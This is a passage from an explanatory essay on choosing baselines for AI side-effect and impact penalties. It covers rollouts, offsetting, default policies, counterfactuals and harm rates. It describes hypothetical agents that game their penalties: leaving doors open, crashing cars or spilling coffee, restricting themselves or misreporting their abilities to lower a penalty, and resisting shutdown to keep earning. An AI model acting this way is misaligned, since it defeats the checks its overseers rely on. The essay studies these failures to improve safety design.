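With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for opening the door, because in the simulation from $x_{OV}$ it does nothing further and the vase breaks. It receives this penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If closing the door takes any time or effort, the agent has a reason to leave it open.

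A measure that counts all changes, as AUP does, makes this worse. A no-op at $x_{OV}$ would let the vase break, so closing the door changes the outcome and the agent incurs a second penalty for saving the vase. A higher penalty weight wouldn't help with either version. It increases the penalty for going out, and at some point the agent stays at home, but closing the door never incurs a smaller penalty than leaving it open.

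The inaction baseline compares every state with $x_H$, where the vase is whole. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for the broken vase in $x_{OB}$ and again in $x_{SB}$, and can avoid both penalties by closing the door. But this baseline also leads an agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

### Why one group made two recommendations

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline with rollouts because it prevented both interference and offsetting in their gridworlds. They called this a "bare minimum" and warned there might be bad incentives they had not considered. None of their gridworlds contained a delayed harm that the agent had to risk to do its task but could still prevent afterwards.

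The door is such a case. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended running the default policy from the start of the episode instead. This also suited their new method, because the proof that it avoids interference depends on a default policy of this kind.

The change of mind is based on argument, since neither paper includes an experiment with the door and the 2020 gridworlds did not test for offsetting. The new recommendation also removed a newly discovered problem by bringing back the known one with the rescued vase, and it needed a further change to be an improvement.

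In July 2020, Krakovna described this as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and keeping the agent from undoing its task. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to undo anything, so it leaves the rescued vase safe but also leaves the door open. Under the inaction baseline, it has a reason to undo all its effects, which means closing the door but also reversing the vase's rescue. The starting-state baseline handles both cases correctly because the vase is whole at the start of each, but it would lead the agent to take the diner's sushi.

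As a compromise, she also proposed keeping the inaction baseline but restarting it from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. On the conveyor belt, the agent gets its reward for lifting the vase, so the new baseline is a world in which the vase is safe, and putting it back counts as damage. The shopper gets no reward until it reaches the store, so its baseline is still the house with the door closed, and it has a reason to close the door.

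This handles both examples, but it requires rewards to be rare and to come only for real progress on the task. If the agent got a small reward for every step towards the store, the baseline would restart at every step and the open door would again become the default. Each restart also drops from the comparison any delayed effects the agent has already set in motion, so Krakovna's version still needs rollouts at those points to catch them.

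### Undoing a means and undoing a purpose

Krakovna and colleagues wrote that undoing an effect is desirable unless the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, so it should close the door afterwards to prevent a draught. But it lifted the vase off the belt to keep the vase whole, so it should not undo that. Lindner and colleagues generalise this into a distinction between states that are instrumental to the task, which the agent may undo, and states that are a consequence of completing it, which the agent should leave alone.

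They suggest turning the distinction into a baseline by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a task with a goal state, the consequences are the nodes that the goal's arrows point to. The baseline should discourage the agent from undoing those consequences but let it undo anything else. If the goal is "vase off the belt", an arrow runs from it to "vase whole", so the agent should not undo the rescue. If the goal is "agent at the store", the arrow runs from the open door to the goal, so the agent may close the door.

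They did not build this, and they left open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state. Goals with unwanted consequences are also a problem. If the shopper arrives with muddy shoes, the mud on the store's floor is a consequence of its being there. This approach would protect the mud along with everything else that follows from the goal, because a causal graph shows what the goal causes but not why anyone wanted it.

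### Paying for the finished state

The 2020 paper proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is done, just as it is rewarded for each step the vase stays intact. This also works for the door, because the shopper gets no reward for an open door and still has a reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues thought it fair to rely on the reward for this, because saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what the agent should do. Lindner and colleagues' three objections are easier to judge with specific tasks in mind.

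The side effects they worry about after completion depend on how much the reward exceeds the penalty. With a reward of 2 a step for the intact vase and a penalty of 1, the agent earns a net 1 a step. If the only safe place for the vase blocks a fire exit, and this adds 0.5 to the penalty, the agent still earns a net 0.5 a step and keeps blocking the exit. A reward of 1.2 would prevent this, but a designer would have to predict both penalties fairly closely to know to choose it.

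Inventing a finished state for a task that lacks one can create a new problem, which strengthens the objection that many tasks have none. If designers reward a shopping agent for every step on which the groceries are in the kitchen, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from eating them. This interference resembles taking the sushi, but it comes from the task reward, so no choice of baseline removes it.

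The last objection, that an agent which keeps earning has a reason to avoid being switched off, applies even to the vase example. An agent that earns a net 1 per step loses 10 if it is shut down ten steps early. The remedy seems adequate for short tasks whose goal can be fully described by the final state. For open-ended work, it requires the designer to list the consequences that matter, which is the list an impact measure was supposed to replace.

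### An agent that restricts itself

In July 2020, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem, which is that impact penalties can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. An agent with consistent preferences normally has no reason to give up reward to restrict its own later choices. If it would do so, its present preferences conflict with its future ones, and it can lose reward without gaining anything in return.

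In his example, a robot gets a reward $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty is AUP's with the stepwise baseline and one auxiliary reward, worth $p$ the first time the robot stands on a red button. At a distance of $n$ squares, the robot could collect $p\gamma^n$ from the red button, so a move from $n$ squares away to $m$ squares away costs $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. The robot starts seven squares from the red button and can reach the blue one in two ways:

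- The direct route takes eight steps. It passes within three squares of the red button and ends seven squares away from it, so the penalties add up to $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$.
- The long route takes 46 steps and leads as far as 30 squares away and back, with penalties of $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$.

Now suppose the robot can also block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, with $n$ above 30, without giving up any task reward. The red button lies to the south, so the robot can't reach it until the block ends, and needs three more steps after that. The robot incurs a one-time penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$ for this delay. It can then take the direct route with no further penalty, because nothing it does on the way changes how soon it could reach the red button.

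With γ = 0.9, $r$ = 2, $p$ = 1 and $n$ = 31, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block south, then direct route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot does best by blocking itself, even though going to the red button was never its goal. The penalty measures what the robot *could* have done, and the block changes only that.

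Armstrong discounts the reward but not the penalties, and the advantage disappears in this layout if the robot is more patient. With γ = 0.99, penalties total 0.08 for the direct route and 0.22 for the block, so the robot does not restrict itself. Restricting itself benefits the robot only if the rises and falls in ability along a route add up to more than the drop that the restriction causes.

Armstrong's title names the inaction and starting-state baselines, and his text opens with a claim about the stepwise baseline, but his argument covers all three. The inaction and starting-state baselines compare the actual robot with one that has stayed seven squares from the red button, so the actual robot incurs a penalty whenever it is closer or further away. It would gain from any easy restriction that kept it from ever being able to reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

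His follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the deviation measure. AUP measures what the agent could achieve with its best available actions, so removing an action changes the penalty. A penalty that depended only on the states, such as a count of broken vases, would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting itself. This distinction has limits, because one can redescribe "the robot may not go south" as a state in which going south has no effect. A formally consistent agent could then still steer itself into such states.

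One commenter made a similar point about AUP itself. If the world model includes the restriction as part of the state, AUP's penalty also defines an ordinary reward function and the formal inconsistency goes away. But the reward still depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which was not intended. Another commenter thought that rewarding the agent for restricting itself might sometimes be good, for example if it became very capable at one narrow task instead of gaining power in general.

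A reader of the follow-up doubted that a restriction could ever come without a downside. If a robot can break its own legs and its designer's model leaves this out, the designer has made a separate mistake. The same reader asked who calculates the penalty. If an outside system calculates it as if the agent were still unrestricted, the restriction would not lower the penalty. But if that system relies on the agent's own report of what it can do, the agent could promise never to take any action with more than the minimum penalty, and avoid nearly all of it.

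The doubt about whether an agent can easily restrict itself seems stronger for robots than for software, where an agent might give up one of its own permissions with a single command. In both cases it matters who calculates the penalty, and choosing a different baseline doesn't settle that question.

### The search for a better baseline

No later work appears to have produced a baseline that allows only desirable offsetting. The most direct attempts change the time horizon of the comparison and the assumptions about what the agent will do.

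Lindner and colleagues object to rollouts in which the agent takes one action and then freezes, because these leave out any later actions it planned, such as how to land after a jump. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action instead. An agent that planned to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But this penalty is calculated before the agent gets outside, and once there, the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

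Naiff and Goel consider judging a whole plan for the next τ steps against an inaction baseline that starts now and covers the same steps. The agent then has a reason to undo its effects within that window, and it isn't penalised for effects that arrive later. They think this may be a reasonable middle ground, since much short-term undoing is useful, as with the door. Reversing old changes is more dangerous because people may have made decisions based on them. That is a good argument against long windows, but a short window still doesn't separate useful undoing from harmful undoing, because an agent can put a vase back on a belt as quickly as it can close a door.

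Another design in their review penalises the *change* in deviation at each step, so the agent is rewarded for moving back towards the baseline, and the total depends only on where it ends up. With an inaction baseline, closing the door cancels the shopper's earlier penalty. Returning the vase to the conveyor belt also cancels that agent's earlier penalty, but the agent gains a single reward of 1 for doing so, whereas the ordinary inaction baseline would penalise it at every step for keeping the vase off the belt.

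*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) changes the goal. It treats side effects as a problem for an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay and should stay able to serve many plausible objectives until then. By that standard, the agent should close the door and keep the rescued vase whole. However, the paper offers a way to score agents. An agent that simply kept its options open would presumably also hold on to the sushi.

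Others have kept the stepwise comparison. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses it to stop the agent from throwing away a rescued vase. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows other scoring functions in place of AUP's Q-values and adjusts the penalty weight during use, but neither change addresses the open-door problem.

The same difficulty can arise in proposals for software agents. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes charging an agent a toll before each consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment. The toll is the risk of loss from the action minus the risk from a fixed safe default, such as saving the email as a draft. Both risks are calculated assuming a fixed policy for later actions. An action that lowers the risk incurs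 no toll but earns no refund. If the assumed policy leaves doors open, the agent is charged the full toll for opening one and gets no refund for closing it. If the policy closes them, the toll for opening a door is small, even if the agent then leaves it open.

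## The car on a winding road: when doing nothing is not safe

Doing nothing can be harmless, as when an email is left as a draft, but if the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car leaves the road at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues used this example in 2019 to show a gap in the stepwise baseline they were recommending. Under this baseline, an agent isn't penalized for a side effect that would also have followed from a no-op. If a no-op means a crash, the agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty.

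### Spilled coffee

Suppose there is an open cup of coffee in the car. At each bend the agent can steer smoothly, steer so sharply that the coffee spills, or do nothing. Count a deviation of 1 if the car is intact on one side of the comparison and wrecked on the other, and another 1 if the coffee is in the cup on one side and spilled on the other. The penalties at a bend are then:

| Action | Outcome | Against a no-op, losses only | Against a no-op, all changes | Against following the road, losses only |
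| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer smoothly | car intact, coffee in cup | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Steer sharply | car intact, coffee spilled | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | car wrecked, coffee spilled | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the measure counts only losses, all three actions score 0. The agent still has a reason to stay on the road, because arriving earns a reward. But it has no reason to protect the coffee, so it will steer sharply and spill it if that saves a second.

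A measure that counts all changes ranks the actions backwards. Suppose the road has ten bends, arriving earns 50 and the penalty weight is 1. Steering smoothly incurs a penalty of 2 per bend, for a total of 30. If the agent spills the coffee at the first bend, the penalty is only 1 per bend, because the coffee is then spilled whether the agent steers or does nothing, and only the car differs. The total is 40, so the agent spills the coffee on purpose. With a weight above 5, even that total is negative, and the agent does best by letting the car crash.

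Inaction rollouts don't fix this. If the agent steers round one bend and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next, so both simulated futures end in the same wreck and differ only in when the car and the coffee are lost.

Under the stepwise baseline, a no-op never incurs a penalty, so an agent driving on a winding road can let the car crash by doing nothing, and no other action would have a lower penalty. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which studies side effects in more complex simulated worlds, warns that this baseline may bias agents towards inaction when safety requires them to act.

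Krakovna and colleagues suggested a remedy, shown in the last column of the table: compare each action with following the road. This puts the three actions in the right order, but the researchers noted that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

### Taking over a moving car

If the car is parked when the agent starts, the inaction baseline correctly counts spilled coffee as a loss. Without the agent's actions, the car would have stayed parked and the cup would still be full.

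*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a similar example with a straight road. The agent accelerates the car from a standstill, after which a no-op keeps it moving at a constant speed. The car is heading toward a red light with a pedestrian crossing. As with the open door, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent the harm, but the inaction baseline does, because the car never moves in that baseline.

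This depends on the car standing still at the start. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human who is already driving. If the agent then did nothing, the car would keep moving with nobody in control. If the handover happens just before the red light, the pedestrian is hit in the baseline world too, so a measure of losses no longer penalises the agent for running the light.

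If the agent did nothing after taking control on a winding road, the car would crash within seconds, so the baseline contains a wrecked car for the rest of the trip. If the measure counts all differences from the baseline, the agent incurs a penalty at every step for having an intact car. Once it has collected its reward, it has a reason to crash, just as the agent at the conveyor belt had a reason to put the vase back. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned of this, and also that such an agent might avoid its task altogether.

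A reader of Krakovna's post suggested comparing both options with the current state instead. Braking changes the current state less than killing someone does, so the agent should brake. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. An agent that is running now and could go on running would incur a large penalty for letting anyone switch it off.

### Two jobs for one policy

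Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the default policy is not meant to be a safe course of action. These statements conflict only if the default policy has a single purpose, and in practice designers use it for two. It is meant to represent what would have happened anyway, so that the agent isn't penalized for it, and to give the agent something safe to do when every other action appears to carry too large a penalty.

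Suppose a driver faints at the wheel and an automatic system takes over. The no-op is a correct baseline for what would have happened anyway, since the car would have crashed without the system. But it is not a safe fallback, because a system that does nothing lets the car crash.

A default policy can also be safe but give the wrong measure of an agent's impact. Suppose a driver in the next lane has dozed off, and an expert in the agent's place would sound the horn. If the expert's behaviour is the default policy, the other driver wakes up in the baseline world, so an agent that stays silent is penalised for an accident it did not cause. Many people would want the agent to sound the horn, but an impact penalty is supposed to cover only the changes an agent makes.

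The same reader asked Krakovna whether an impact measure should evaluate the baseline itself, since the baseline is not always what should happen, as with the pedestrian. She answered that specifying what should happen usually takes human input about the particular environment, and impact measures are generally meant to avoid relying on such input. In her view, if an agent is never deployed and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

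That reasoning fits the driver who fainted, but not a healthy driver who hands over the wheel, because that driver would still be steering if nobody had deployed the agent. The no-op then leads to a crash that would not otherwise have happened, so it fails at both jobs. Krakovna's account describes the first job correctly, but a designer who accepts it still has to find a policy that does that job.

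### Who supplies the default

The no-op takes the least knowledge to define. In a gridworld, the programmer supplies it as a fifth action alongside the four moves, and Turner and colleagues assume that one exists. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) also require it to have the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. In a car, an engineer has to decide what the no-op does. A released steering wheel tends to straighten, while a motor that holds its last position keeps the car turning. Someone who knows the hardware can choose between them, but either choice may take the car off the road.

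In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues noted that an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein defines doing nothing as staying switched off, and that this is hard to write as a policy in an environment without a no-op action. Lindner and colleagues add that a world where the agent was never deployed can differ slightly from one where it is present and does nothing. The difference is much larger for a car with a healthy driver, because switching the system off in mid-bend leaves nobody steering, whereas a human would be in control if it had never been switched on.

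To use the second version, a designer has to predict what people would do without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, under which people keep improving things. In its gridworld example, which uses illustrative numbers, that world has a value of about 7.8, with about 4.1 from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from what they go on to do. A default that froze human activity would therefore miss almost half the value. The paper treats the designer as uncertain about these probabilities, partly from ignorance and partly because writing them down takes time and effort.

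Lindner and colleagues suggest using a baseline policy that experts know to be safe. They warn that designing one can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties can be used for continuous control tasks, such as driving, in which the agent has to keep acting.

A safe default policy for the car is hard to specify. A designer who chooses "follow the road" needs to know how fast the car should take each bend and what it should do when a lane is closed. Following the road is also the wrong baseline if the task is to turn into a farm track. A policy that handles all of this would already do most of what a self-driving car does. "Slow down and stop at the side" is simpler, but it is a poor choice in a narrow tunnel.

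An expert policy also sets a high standard, and doing worse than a very good reference need not be harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes this objection to a definition of reward hacking that leaves the choice of reference policy open. A car would be penalized for braking a little less smoothly than an expert, even if its passengers are better off than they would be without it.

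The last candidate for the default is what people do now. The same paper cites a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for a setting in which the agent can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. The people who currently do the work supply this default, either in person or through records of their decisions. Nobody has to define safe driving, but the designer needs either data from conditions like those the agent will face or a human who is ready to take over.

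Such a default is only as good as the practice it copies. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learned treatment policies from a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of measurements each. They scored every policy on its expected outcome and on its harm rate, which is the estimated share of cases where a treatment does worse than a reference treatment. In one typical setting the results were:

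| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Learned, with a penalty for harm | 5.112 | 0.081 |

Historical treatment did slightly worse than random choice on both counts. This is probably weaker evidence about doctors than it seems, because Li and colleagues describe the historical policy as approximated by how often each treatment was used overall, which would leave out any skill in matching treatments to patients. A designer who used summary records like these to define current practice as the default could lose the part of that practice that made it safe.

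Turner suggested another option in the comments on Krakovna's post, training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each step. On the winding road, this could be a mediocre driver that stays in its lane. The penalty would then discourage large departures from ordinary driving, and the agent would in effect be improving on a crude policy. Training that policy requires examples of normal behaviour or a reward for it, so this again relies on somebody knowing what normal driving looks like.

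### Methods that take the default as given

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues said that choosing a default policy was outside the scope of their paper and assumed that someone would supply one. *SafeLife 1.0* likewise described finding the best baseline for training as an unsolved problem and left it to future work.

Formal definitions of harm treat the default as an input too. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires anyone judging whether an action was harmful to name the action or policy they are comparing it with. It gives no general method for choosing one and argues that being able to choose is an advantage, since no single default suits every situation. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of utility and counts an event as harmful if it causes the outcome to fall below that level. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending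 the patient's life, the paper interprets this as a disagreement about the right default.

These definitions help clarify what a dispute is about. But a car's designer has to resolve the dispute before the car drives off, and an agent that computes its own penalty at every step needs an answer for every situation it meets.

Li and colleagues' method needs a reference action, which the user either fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. The user also ranks the possible actions beforehand, for example by cost or by how drastic they are. For the HIV data, Li and colleagues sorted the treatments into four groups and used group 0, which covers six combinations of drug categories, as the reference. The method therefore compares treatments with one kind of treatment, not with leaving patients untreated. If the reference treatment suits a patient badly, another bad treatment can count as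 harmless if it does no worse, much as spilling coffee in a car can count as harmless when the car would otherwise have crashed.

For language-model agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also takes its baseline action as given and uses it as both the safe fallback and the reference point.

When doing nothing is harmless, as it often is for an agent that drafts emails, one action can serve as both the baseline for the penalty and the agent's fallback. For a car, a designer could separate the two. The penalty would compare the agent's driving with what the human driver would have done, and the fallback would be to slow down and pull over. The fallback requires knowledge of roads and vehicles that engineers can test on a track, but computing the penalty requires predicting how a particular person would have driven a stretch of road that the agent drove instead.

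## The AI that was never switched on: what kind of counterfactual a baseline is

To compare an agent's world with a world without the agent, a designer has to decide how the world without it comes about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses a world in which people have built the AI but it never turns on.

### The noisy wire

Their AI maximises its task score minus a weighted impact score $R$, which compares the world in which the AI comes on with the world in which it stays off. To give both worlds a probability, they make the AI's start depend on a signal in a wire that runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The event $X$ is that the signal gets through and the AI comes on, and $\neg X$ is that the gas blocks the signal.

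The wire has to fail sometimes because of how conditional probability works. For a vase, say, the baseline is

$$P(\text{vase whole} \mid \neg X) = \frac{P(\text{vase whole and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

If the AI were certain to come on, the formula would give 0/0 and there would be no baseline. But the chance of failure can be very small. If the gas blocks one signal in a million and the vase survives in 90% of those cases, the formula gives 0.9, the same as if the gas blocked half the signals. Designers can therefore have a baseline and still be almost certain to get a working AI.

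However, people who find the AI off would react. Armstrong and Levinstein note that they would probably question their probability estimates and try to turn it on again. The baseline is then a world in which engineers look for the fault and perhaps restart the AI within hours, which is quite different from a world in which nobody built it. If the AI would do great damage once restarted, the baseline includes that damage, and doing the same damage now hardly counts as a deviation. Making the failure more likely would reduce people's surprise, but it would also leave them without their AI more often. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to other proposals for making an AI disregard such reactions but don't go into detail.

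They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that people outside can't see whether it is on. This is meant to make the two worlds more alike, so that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. But a useful AI has to send something out, and a coherent message would reveal that it is on, so something else in the box, such as a chatbot or a random selector, has to produce a message when the AI is off.

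In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is off, a random selector picks one. The owners later announce whether that stock did better than all the others. $R$ compares only worlds in which they announce that it did, so the baseline is a world in which the AI stayed off and the selector happened to pick the best stock, a one-in-a-thousand chance. The profit is the same in both worlds, so it doesn't count as impact, but taking over the stock exchange would.

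This could also prevent offsetting. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt would have no reason to put it back if the baseline were a world in which the vase came off the belt by luck. But this works only if the task could succeed by luck, because otherwise there is no such world to compare with.

### Conditioning, intervention and unit-level counterfactuals

Armstrong and Levinstein condition on $\neg X$, which means they look only at the worlds where the AI stays off and ask what else is true there. They say in a footnote that a causal supposition might better measure what the AI being on *causes*, rather than what it is *evidence* for, but they set this aside for simplicity.

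Conditioning on the AI being off and intervening to turn it off give different baselines if something other than the gas can stop the signal. Suppose the gas blocks it once in a million times, and an earthquake cuts the wire nine times in a million. If the AI is off, there is then a 90% chance that an earthquake has struck. A baseline found by conditioning would therefore probably include broken windows, and intact windows would count as a deviation. If the designer instead cuts the wire in a causal model and leaves everything else alone, the probability of an earthquake doesn't change. Conditioning works when only the gas can block the signal, because the gas's fluctuations have nothing to do with the rest of the world, like the coin toss that assigns patients in a medical trial.

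Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a lawn sprinkler that is on half the time to distinguish three kinds of question:

- *Conditioning:* if the grass is healthy, how likely is it that the sprinkler is on? In the example, the answer is 90%, because watered grass is usually healthy.
- *Intervention:* if somebody transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, how likely is it that the sprinkler is on? The answer is still 50%, because new grass doesn't turn on a sprinkler.
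- *Unit-level counterfactual:* this particular lawn is healthy, so would it also have been healthy with the sprinkler off?

To answer the last question, we first use the healthy grass to update our beliefs about the lawn's hidden circumstances, such as its soil. We then switch the sprinkler off in the model, keep those circumstances the same, and work out what follows.

Experiments can't settle such questions, even with unlimited data. Suppose they show that 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. At least two models fit these results. In the first, 90% of lawns need water and the other 10% are healthy only if dry. In the second, 80% need water, 10% are healthy either way and 10% are never healthy. If the sprinkler is on at random half the time, the chance that a healthy lawn would also have been healthy with the sprinkler off is 10% in the first model and 20%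 in the second. Carey gives a similar pair of models, though their probabilities need a slight adjustment for the two to match exactly.

### A vase in the wind

The choice matters for an impact penalty whenever chance is involved. Suppose a vase stands at an open window, and there is a 50% chance that a gust will break it tonight if a robot does nothing. The robot could instead hang a badly balanced shutter. A gust would press the shutter into place and leave the vase safe, but without a gust the shutter would fall and break a vase that would otherwise have survived.

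The penalty might be the chance of ending up with a broken vase that would have been intact by default, or it might be the increase in the overall breakage rate:

| Comparison with doing nothing | Robot does nothing | Robot hangs the shutter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken but would have been intact, same weather in both worlds | 0 | 0.5 |
| Broken but would have been intact, weather drawn separately | 0.25 | 0.25 |
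| Difference in overall breakage rates | 0 | 0 |

If the weather is the same in both worlds, an idle robot changes nothing, and the owner loses a vase to the shutter on every calm night. If the weather is drawn separately, the actual vase breaks with probability 0.5 and the baseline vase survives with probability 0.5, so the result is 0.25 for both actions. The robot is then penalized for doing nothing, and it could avoid the penalty by carrying the vase indoors. The breakage rates don't distinguish the two actions, because half the vases break either way.

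Whether the last result is a fault depends on the purpose of the penalty. If a hundred households had such a robot, about 50 would lose a vase because of the shutter, and about 50 others would keep one because of it. Someone who cares only about the number of vases would have no objection, but the owners who lost one could fairly complain that the robot broke it.

AUP compares expected values, so for an auxiliary reward that depends only on the vase, the shutter incurs no penalty. It does incur one if the robot already knows the weather, because the values then differ. On a calm night, for example, doing nothing keeps the vase and hanging the shutter breaks it. Averaging hides only the chance events that the agent's current state leaves undetermined.

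In their example of a person who knocks over a vase 10% of the time, Krakovna and colleagues wanted to compare the agent's future with the default future under the same chance events. But their formula for worlds with chance draws the two futures separately. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets credit for a future task that needs the vase only if the vase survives in both futures. If the agent does nothing, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it keeps the person out, the probability rises to 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interfere. If the two futures shared their chance events, the probability would be 0.9 whether or not the agent interfered. This is why their proof for deterministic worlds doesn't extend to worlds with chance unless the two futures share their chance events.

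Carey's definition of impact does keep all chance events the same under both policies. It averages the distance between a variable's value under the agent's policy and its value under the baseline policy. In one of the thesis's examples, a system recommends posts, and the baseline is the opinions that users would have held if they had seen only inert posts. Nobody can observe both sets of opinions in the same user, so Carey suggests comparing the distributions of opinions instead, which an experiment can measure. As with the vase, this comparison can miss an impact. If the system turns a thousand left-wing users right-wing and a thousand right-wing users left-wing, the distribution stays the same.

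### The harm rate

Medicine has the same difficulty, because no patient receives both treatments at once. Li and colleagues define the harm rate, which their method penalises, at the level of the individual:

$$HR(x; a, a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid X = x\big)$$

$Y(a)$ is a patient's outcome under treatment $a$, $Y(a')$ is the same patient's outcome under the reference treatment $a'$, and $X$ here is the patient's current condition. In a constructed example with four patients and two rounds of treatment, always operating gives the best total outcome, 30, but half the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only in the first round lowers the total to 29 but halves the harm rate.

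Estimating this rate from records takes two assumptions. One is that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of treatment and its result. This is standard in causal inference, and it is enough for estimating average effects. The harm rate also depends on how a patient's two possible outcomes go together, and records never show both. Li and colleagues therefore use a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into one, with a correlation ρ that the user sets beforehand. For normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is then

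$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the average outcome, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the records show that treatment $a$ is better by 1 on average and that both standard deviations are 1. The same records are compatible with different harm rates, depending on ρ. The harm rate is 24% if ρ = 0, meaning the patient's luck is drawn separately for each treatment, and 16% if ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 1, the luck is fully shared, so every patient gains exactly 1 and the harm rate is 0.

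Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ. At the middle of their three penalty weights, their policy for HIV patients had a harm rate of 0.081 with ρ = 0, 0.109 with ρ = 0.5 and 0.113 with ρ = 1. A policy that ignored harm had a rate of 0.268 for all three values of ρ, and the rates for random and historical treatment didn't change either. Under the formula, changing ρ would normally change a fixed policy's harm rate, so the evaluation presumably used a single ρ throughout. If so, the results show that the learned policy isn't very sensitive to ρ, but not how sensitive the harm estimates are.

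Sometimes we can give a range for the share of vases harmed without using ρ. If only 2% of vases break after an action, then at most 2% broke that would otherwise have stayed intact. But experiments would show a 50% breakage rate both with and without the shutter, so it could harm anywhere from 0 to 50% of vases.

### An agent that can predict its own action

The counterfactuals so far assume that someone outside the world changes the action and observes what follows. An agent that computes its own baseline has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, which is harder if the agent is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Alexei, who plays a video game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy's choice of action is therefore another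 fact about that world.

The five-and-ten problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero, and the expected result of taking the $5 is 0/0. A cleaning robot that is certain it will move a box has the same problem when it calculates what would happen if it did nothing.

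An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse and actually take the $5. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $S$. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
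2. The first half of $S$ is then true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
3. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true, and the agent can prove this too.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", one can prove $S$.
5. So there is a proof of $S$, and the agent takes the $5.

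Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because it rejects the $10.

A similar error could disable an impact penalty. If an agent wrongly predicts that a vase would break even if the agent did nothing, the penalty no longer counts breaking the vase as a loss. The agent can't discover this mistake unless it sometimes does nothing.

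A little uncertainty helped with the noisy wire, and here it gets rid of the 0/0, but it may not give a useful baseline. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and it requires the agent's model to give every possible history some probability. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. But if every sensible hypothesis rules out the agent doing nothing, conditioning on doing nothing leaves only the random hypothesis, and the baseline is noise.

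Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an agent that always goes left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to be disastrous. Similarly, if a robot stops only when it is faulty, a baseline in which it stops would compare its work with a world in which it has broken down.

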